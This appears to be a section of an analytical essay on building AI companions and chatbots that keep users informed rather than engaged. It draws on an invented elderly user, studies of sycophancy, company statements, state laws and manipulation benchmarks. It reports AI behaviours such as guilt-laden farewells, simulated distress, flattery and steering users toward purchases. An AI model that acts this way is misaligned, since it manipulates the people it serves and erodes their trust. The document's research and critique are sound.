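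*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. A company doesn't need one to stop using a line that makes people stay when they want to leave, and it shouldn't treat every user who is fond of its chatbot as an addict.

### Whether informedness is the right goal

Daniel, an invented user, is 71 and has talked to an AI companion most evenings since his wife died. He talks about her, football and his day. He doesn't do this to learn anything, and scoring the companion on his knowledge would reward it for turning their conversations into lessons.

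But Daniel will also ask the companion about a letter from his landlord, because the companion is there when he opens it. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a report on a Stanford workshop, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". More than half of the people still using chatbots at the end of the Character.AI study described several kinds of use. A companion will therefore affect what people believe, whether or not its developers planned for that.

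Making a companion more useful doesn't necessarily make it safer. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 248,830 Reddit posts about AI companions and found signs of disrupted lives more often when the companion acted as a coach (25% of posts) or guardian (19%) than in other roles. The researchers inferred these signs from what people chose to post, so the figures don't show that coaching causes harm.

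A company could treat keeping Daniel informed in one of three ways. It could make his knowledge the objective. It could aim for his well-being and set a limit on false beliefs. Or it could aim for his well-being and require the companion to inform him only when he could lose something important by being wrong or unaware.

| Situation | Knowledge as the objective | Limit on false beliefs | Duty when facts are at stake |
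|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel talks about his wife | Looks for something to teach him | Listens | Listens |
| He gets the year of a cup final wrong | Corrects him | Corrects him if every error counts | Lets it pass |
| He thinks he can ignore the landlord's letter | Explains the letter and some housing law | Corrects him | Corrects him and gives the deadline |
| He has never heard of a heating grant he could claim | Tells him | May say nothing | Tells him |

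The last row shows the main weakness of a limit on false beliefs. Daniel believes nothing false about the grant, so the companion could stay within its limit while he goes without the money. The duty covers this case without affecting most evenings, so it is the best of the three for a companion.

The companion should never say anything false to comfort a user, even when little is at stake. If training rewards pleasant conversations, the model may learn to judge that the facts rarely matter, so a separate model should make that judgement. People should also review a sample of the conversations in which the companion stayed silent, with users' consent.

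Well-being is a difficult objective too. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100, with no lasting benefit. A company that rewarded its companion for users' mood after each conversation would probably make the companion warmer without making users better off. The company should compare well-being between groups of users after some months, as it would compare their scores on a knowledge test.

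### Kindness against informativeness

Even with the right goal, a companion sometimes has to choose between comforting Daniel and telling him something. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, measured how models make this choice. They gave models short scenes in which, for example, someone asks how their cake tasted, along with the speaker's true opinion from one to five stars. The model picked one of eight replies. The researchers then estimated the weights in a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech:

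U = ω_inf·U_inf + ω_soc·U_soc + ω_pre·U_pre

U_inf is the logarithm of the probability that the listener works out the true rating. U_soc is the rating the listener will infer on average, since a higher rating feels better. U_pre measures how well the speaker comes across as having the intended mix of honesty and kindness.

An invented example, which leaves out the third term, shows how the weights change the reply. In it, a cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" gives one star a probability of 80% and expects an average rating of 1.2. The figures are 30% and 2.3 for "not amazing", and 1% and 4.8 for "amazing".

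| Weight on information / kindness | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" | "Amazing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | **0.06** | −0.50 | −2.72 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.49 | **0.55** | 0.10 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.60 | **2.92** |

In the original study of people, those who wanted to be both informative and kind tended to use indirect phrases such as "not amazing" for bad work. When language models were told to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, they shifted much more than people with the same aim toward giving less weight to information and more to how they came across. Murthy and colleagues had expected this pattern from a sycophantic model, one that projects kindness without giving much weight to either the truth or the listener's feelings. The pattern was stronger when models did a little extra reasoning. Models told to pursue both goals were more balanced.

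The models date from 2025 or earlier and chose from fixed replies, so they may behave differently in open conversation. Still, a company that instructs its companion only to be warm and supportive seems likely to run into problems, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o also suggests. The instructions should name both goals. The company should also compare several base models before it starts, because the choice of base model seemed to matter more than the feedback data in Murthy and colleagues' training runs.

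### Ending a conversation, or the relationship

When Daniel says he is going to bed, the companion could reply, "Good night, Daniel. I hope the clinic goes well tomorrow." If it hasn't yet told him that his answer to the landlord is due at noon, it should add that to the same message. The hint in the farewell experiment worked by announcing news and withholding it, but a companion with something important to say can tell Daniel and let him leave.

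The goodbye doesn't need to be cold. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Before each release, the company could repeat the audit of 200 simulated goodbyes and cancel the launch if any reply pressed the user to stay.

Leaving for good is harder. Knox, Bradford and colleagues point out in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) that these relationships have no natural end, and describe Replika users who felt guilty about deleting or neglecting their companions. De Freitas suggests this is partly because people feel an urge to look after a companion that simulates distress, so leaving feels like abandoning someone in need as well as giving up a comfort. De Freitas would keep availability, validation and empathy, but remove simulated distress and guilt.

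If Daniel says he is thinking of deleting the app, the companion could answer, "That's fine, and you don't need to look after me. Would you like a copy of your notes first?" Knox and colleagues mention a gentler fiction, in which the companion moves on to a happy life of its own, as some Tamagotchi virtual pets did. That story might suit a game, but a companion meant to inform people shouldn't present it to Daniel as fact.

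### Messages the companion sends first

A message such as "I've missed you today, are you ignoring me?" gives Daniel no information and invites him to feel sorry for the companion. A better message would be, "You asked me to remind you about the hearing. It's at ten tomorrow, and you'll need the letter." The farewell experiments didn't test opening messages, but the first example uses the same appeal to guilt.

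The company could limit such messages to reminders Daniel has asked for and information he would be worse off getting late. He might also agree to a check-in after a bad night. If he doesn't answer it, the companion should wait for him to write, unless he has agreed to a plan for emergencies.

### Memory and updates

Memory looks less risky than warmth. Kirk and colleagues gave half of their participants a model that could remember their earlier conversations. People clearly noticed, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 compared with 33 for the model without access, but memory made little difference to attachment or well-being. It did make people see the model as slightly more of a friend, and the study lasted only a month, which is short for a relationship.

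Memory can also help a companion inform people. If Daniel asks about the letter again, the companion could say, "Last week we worked out that you have to reply by Friday. Have you sent it?" It should also remember its own mistakes so that it can correct them.

But memory can make a companion hard to leave, and an update can take away what someone has grown used to. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when a companion's personality changes. The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* includes a study of 25 Replika users in which updates and glitches broke their trust. In a survey De Freitas describes, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and they expected to mourn only a pet more.

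Daniel should therefore be able to read, correct, delete and export what the companion has stored. Before an update, it could tell him, "From Monday I'll run on a newer model and may sound different. Your notes will stay the same, and you can keep the old version until March." He can then plan for the change, or leave and take his notes with him.

### Disagreeing with a friend

Suppose Daniel wants to send $5,000 to a woman he met online, who says she needs it for a hospital bill. A good friend would tell him kindly and plainly, "I can see you want to help her. But scammers often ask for emergency money before you've met. Could you ask for the hospital's name and call it yourself before you send anything?" A companion trained to please him might praise his generosity instead, while one trained only to inform him might recite statistics about fraud.

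An indirect phrase like "not amazing" is fine for describing a cake, but Daniel could miss a warning about sending money if it were worded that way. The more he stands to lose, the more direct the companion should be. If he hears the warning and still wants to send the money, the decision is his. If he asks whether to forgive his brother, no fact will settle it, so the companion can help him think through his reasons without pushing him towards an answer.

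### Correcting a false belief in distress

Suppose Daniel writes one night that his landlord's letter means he will be on the street by Friday. Friday is only the deadline for replying, and the landlord would need a court order to remove him. The companion could say, "That must have been a frightening thing to read. Friday is the date to reply by, not the date you'd have to leave. Shall we go through the letter together?" This acknowledges his fear first, then gives him the one fact that changes what he does next. The companion can explain the rest of the law in the morning.

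The choice is harder when the truth offers no comfort. Daniel may say that his wife would have lived if he had called the ambulance an hour earlier. The companion doesn't know whether he's right, and "nothing you did would have mattered" might be false. It could answer, "I don't know whether an hour would have changed anything. Her doctor might be able to tell you, if you ever want to ask. It sounds as though you've been carrying this on your own." Daniel has no decision to make tonight that depends on the answer, so the companion doesn't need to pursue the question.

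If Daniel may be in danger, the companion should first help him reach a crisis line or someone nearby. De Freitas cites audits in which companion apps often responded badly to signs of depression or self-harm, so a company should test these conversations separately before launch.

### Pointing to people and sources

A vague suggestion like "have you thought of talking to someone?" is easy to ignore. For the landlord's letter, the companion could link to the court's page on how to reply and say, "Your sister dealt with the same landlord last year. Do you want to ring her tomorrow? I can write down what to ask." The link would let Daniel check the advice, and the offer would give him a reason to talk to somebody who knows him.

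Reminders to see other people may achieve little on their own. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the text version mentioned the value of human relationships and suggested social activities more often than the voice versions. Yet its users were slightly lonelier and more dependent than voice users when the analysis held usage time constant. The versions differed in many other ways, so this isn't evidence that reminders fail. A company could test reminders by giving a random group of users specific suggestions, like the one about Daniel's sister, then asking those users and the rest how much time they spend with other people.

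### Whether users would leave for a stickier companion

A company that lets Daniel go might lose him to a competitor that tries to keep him. The hint supports this worry, since it kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit.

But keeping someone for another minute is different from keeping them for a year. De Freitas and colleagues note that people use companion apps for long sessions and that many eventually leave. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm versions' lead in engagement shrank by about 0.36 points per session. At that rate, the remaining 4 points would disappear after about eleven more sessions.

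But people can return to something they no longer like as much. Users of the warm versions were 5.8 points more interested in having an AI companion in future, even as the appeal wore off. In the Character.AI study, 108 of the 439 people in the second survey had quit. Those who had used it most intensively at the start were more likely to stay, but using it mainly for companionship made no detectable difference. People may stay more out of habit than closeness, so a company that chooses not to build the habit may lose users.

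The cost may still be bearable for a companion that charges a subscription. Scientific American reports that fees for extra features tend to be $10 to $20 a month. Suppose a companion designed to retain people charges $15 and loses 8% of its subscribers each month. The average subscriber stays 12.5 months and pays $187.50. If a companion that lets people go loses 10% a month, the average falls to 10 months and $150. It would have to charge $18.75 a month to earn the same from each person, assuming the higher price didn't drive more of them away. A free app that sells advertising can't make up the difference by raising its price, and would be at a disadvantage unless the law held its rivals to the same rules.

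## Judging whether a company has changed its objective

A company may lose some subscribers if its companion lets Daniel go to bed, but it loses nothing by announcing such a policy and may even attract customers. A regulator, journalist, buyer or board member who is told that a product is no longer designed to maximize engagement therefore needs evidence that the company couldn't easily produce if the claim were false. It also helps to ask exactly what has changed, since a company can add a term to its ranking formula while keeping the same launch tests, team goals and overall goal.

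### Five checks and the evidence for each

The launch test is the first thing to examine, because it determines which version people use. An assessor can request every launch decision from the past six months, with each change's measured effect on return visits and on knowledge, or a proxy for it. Decisions where the two clearly moved in opposite directions show which one the company puts first. If there were ten of these among 40 decisions, and the company favoured return visits in nine of the ten, it is still optimising for retention, whichever measure is listed as the main one in its launch document. A single cancelled launch chosen by the press office would be much weaker evidence.

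The next thing to check is what product teams are paid for. This requires both the bonus formula and the actual payouts, because the formula alone can mislead. Suppose half of each team's bonus depends on users' knowledge and half on the number of daily users. Most single product changes affect users' knowledge too little to measure, so every team gets about the same score on that half, and the differences in pay come from the number of daily users. A company could avoid this by basing all its product teams' bonuses on one shared annual result from a test of users' knowledge.

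A holdout group, made up of users who don't get the change, shows whether the change affected users. The company should be able to report the group's size, its start and end dates, and its scores on the same knowledge test everyone else takes. It should also give an outsider the plan in advance, so that it can't quietly drop the group if the results look bad. If running an old model for a year would be too expensive or give some users worse answers, a chatbot developer could instead train the current model with and without the new reward, and give the version without it to a few thousand people.

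Outsiders should write the questions for the knowledge test, draw the sample from the company's full list of users, and have a contractual right to publish the result. An advisory board doesn't meet this standard. Companies do allow outside evaluation when customers demand it. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI is developing pilots in which the measurement firms DoubleVerify and IAS evaluate brand suitability for advertisers.

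The last thing to ask for is the company's rule for choosing between informedness and retention when they conflict. A usable rule states how much retention the company will give up for a given gain in informedness, such as up to 0.3% of daily users for a gain of 0.05 SD in knowledge, and names the person who can overrule it. "We put users first" is too vague to settle a conflict. A company that believes the two goals never conflict has probably not measured both. The best evidence that the objective has changed is a product change that lost the company some users and was still in place a year later.

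### OpenAI's statements

OpenAI makes a good test case because it has published its aims several times. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It said that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, but also that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI therefore distanced itself from engagement but kept retention as a measure of success.

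| Check | What the August 2025 statement offers | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Launch test | Names finished tasks and return visits as measures, but gives no rule for launches | No |
| Pay | Nothing | No |
| Holdout group | Nothing, though it promises better measures of long-term usefulness | No |
| Outside knowledge test | Over 90 physicians helped build marking schemes for conversations, and outside researchers give feedback on safeguards | No, because they assess the chatbot and not what users know |
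| Conflict rule | Prefers finished tasks to time spent, but doesn't rank finished tasks against return visits | In part |

This is a harsh standard for a blog post. OpenAI may do more internally than it publishes, and it promised to help people learn, among other things, but never to make informing them its objective. A board member could ask for the missing documents. The post also announced a pop-up that asks users during long sessions whether it's a good time for a break, which would be easy to test. OpenAI could withhold the pop-up from a random group of users and report whether everyone else had shorter sessions.

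OpenAI went further in January 2026, when it was preparing to introduce advertisements. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) includes the principle "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", puts users' trust and experience above revenue, and promises that advertisements won't influence answers. Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust* reports a fuller order of priority from the company's monetisation leadership: user trust, then user value, advertiser value and revenue. That order is closer to a conflict rule than anything in the August post. However, the principle covers time spent but not return visits, and a company that treats returning as proof of usefulness could count more visits as more user value.

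OpenAI was still citing its advertising principles on 5 October 2026, when *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced a new visual format and put ChatGPT's reach at 1.2 billion people a week. Nine days later, eight US states sued the company, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which encouraged users to trust it and spend more time with it (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young people and pointed to its parental controls and break reminders (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations, but the lawsuits may eventually reveal how OpenAI makes launch decisions, because litigation can force a company to hand over internal records.

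### How the source of revenue affects the goal

In *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot Claude free of advertisements. It argued that even advertisements kept separate from Claude's answers would give the company a reason to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation may be short. It added that advertising incentives tend to grow once a company builds them into its revenue targets.

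The argument is sound but limited, and Anthropic overstates it when it writes that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer". The company earns money from subscriptions and business contracts, and customers who stop using a product tend to cancel, so it still has a reason to keep people using Claude. It has also promised to explain any change to the policy, which is weaker than promising not to change it. The statement rules out one motive for chasing engagement but provides no evidence about launch tests, pay or what users know.

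How strongly advertising rewards engagement depends on what advertisers pay for. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that advertisers can pay by the view or by the click. Paying by the view rewards longer conversations, since each new message is a chance to show another advertisement. Paying by the click rewards conversations that lead the user to a shop, however short they are, so the risk is more that the assistant will steer the conversation toward products than that it will prolong it. In Anthropic's example, a user can't sleep, and an assistant funded by advertising has a reason to look for something to sell them.

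For now, advertising brings in little per person. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and more than a billion weekly users, which is less than a dollar a year per user. ChatGPT Go, the cheapest paid plan, launched in the US at $8 a month, or $96 a year, so one subscriber brought in about as much as advertising to a hundred average users. This may not last, since advertising revenue reached that rate in under 200 days.

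Under a flat subscription, every extra message costs the company money, so its most profitable customer renews every month and rarely opens the app. The company then has no reason to prolong a conversation, but it still has a reason to make people feel they can't do without the product. Charging for each use rewards longer conversations. If a developer charges by the word, the 900-word lecture on municipal borrowing earns six times as much as a 150-word answer that explains the state grant. Businesses that buy this way watch their bills and can push for shorter answers, but a consumer may mistake length for thoroughness.

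Companion apps are under more pressure than general assistants. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) cites research that under 5% of their users subscribe. At Character.AI's price of $9.99 a month, a 5% rate would bring in about 50 cents per user each month towards the cost of running the service. Meta's engineers stated engagement as the goal for its characters, and Knox and colleagues note that the makers of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion, explicitly optimised it for engagement.

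Character.AI's owner, which is now bankrupt, had voluntarily restricted what minors could do on the app. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that a buyer could reverse those limits, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Anyone relying on a company's pledge should therefore check whether it would bind a new owner.

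Public funding weakens the link between visits and income but doesn't remove it. A public broadcaster earns nothing from an extra visit to its news agent, but it has to persuade politicians that people use its services, so it may still count visits. However, it has less reason to avoid an agent that answers in one message.

A benefit corporation is a company whose directors may, and in some states must, weigh a public benefit against shareholders' returns. In Delaware the company's charter names the benefit, and only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue directors for failing to balance it against returns. A charter could name keeping users informed as the benefit, which would be stronger evidence of a changed objective than a blog post because changing the charter takes a shareholder vote. The benefit would need to be that specific, since "benefiting humanity" is too broad to settle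 a disagreement about whether to launch a product.

### What the law requires

None of the laws described here requires a company to leave its users better informed. Most deal with disclosure, self-harm and the protection of children, and a company can comply with them while optimising for return visits.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. Operators must also maintain and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of $1,000 per violation or their actual damages.

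Earlier versions of the bill would have gone further. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes a duty to take reasonable steps against offering unpredictable rewards and encouraging increased engagement. A later analysis for the California Legislature extends this to encouraging more "usage, or response rates". The enacted text contains neither rule, so readers of coverage of the drafts could easily think California banned engagement tactics for all companions.

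California added a second law in September 2026. From July 2027, the California Legislature's *SB 1119* requires operators to document a risk assessment for minors before they release a new or substantially modified companion, and to undergo independent child-safety audits. This comes closest to regulating a launch test, although the test concerns harm to children rather than users' knowledge. The audit reports will be confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), so regulators may learn from them but buyers and journalists won't.

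New York's 2025 law covers users of all ages. Operators must have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring people to help (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). They must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025).

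The state passed a much stricter law for minors in 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) prohibits twelve kinds of feature, including flattery, emotional appeals and unprompted questions about the user's feelings, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It also prohibits outputs that optimise engagement, but only where they override the chatbot's safety guardrails, so a company can still optimise for engagement within those guardrails. The rules apply to each user until the operator has established that the user is an adult.

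This law could even make a chatbot less informative. It bars the use of health or personal information that a child shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts, the chatbot may not be allowed to use the allergy information to warn them.

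Other states have taken a middle course. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve laws passed by September 2026, nine of which take effect only in 2027. All except New York's and Rhode Island's add duties towards minors, which generally include taking reasonable measures against the use of points, rewards or other means to maximise engagement. California has also banned addictive features on social media for users under 16 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

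European law goes further in regulating how feeds are designed. The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their systems create, including risks to civic discourse, and undergo independent audits. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll and autoplay, breached the act. The act also lets approved researchers request internal data to study these risks, which could help outsiders check a holdout group. But a platform can reduce a risk to civic discourse without showing that anyone knows more, and it is less clear how far the act applies to private companion chats. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

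### What outsiders can test for themselves

Someone without access to a company's records can still test how its chatbot behaves. DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, sends a model 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including flattery and attempts to build a friendship that keeps the user coming back. Other language models rate the replies. Across 14 models, most of them from 2024, these behaviours appeared in 48% of cases on average.

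HumaneBench, released later in 2025, tests each model with its usual instructions, with instructions to put people's well-being first, and with instructions to disregard it. Most models behaved acceptably by default but became harmful when told to disregard well-being. A model's good score therefore doesn't show that a companion app will behave well if another company built the app on that model and added its own instructions. Developers have also replaced most of the models in both benchmarks, so a buyer should rerun the prompts on the actual product instead of relying on published scores.

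In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) object that DarkBench uses a model as the judge and so leaves out users' perceptions. They showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants readily spotted false authority and commercial bias, but often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness or took them for ordinary help. Some preferred the manipulative reply even after recognising the manipulation. The study is small, but it suggests that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a company has removed such tactics from its product.

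Benchmarks of single replies also miss what happens between conversations, such as notifications, and what builds up over weeks, such as a companion's use of its memories. Like tests for flattery, they fail to detect omissions, such as leaving out the state grant.

For companions, an outsider could repeat the test of 200 simulated goodbyes on the consumer app, using both new and month-old accounts. Even if none of the 200 replies presses the user to stay, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no cases in n attempts is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is about 5% when r is 3/n. On a service with a million goodbyes a day, a rate of 1.5% would mean 15,000 such replies a day.

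Advertising allows another test. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, free users can turn off advertisements in exchange for fewer messages a day. A journalist could open free accounts with and without advertisements and ask each the same few hundred questions. People who don't know which account produced each reply could then count the replies that end by enticing the user to continue or drift towards something to buy. A clear difference would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise that advertisements don't influence answers. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because the same model could serve both accounts, and any effect of advertising on its training would then appear equally in both.
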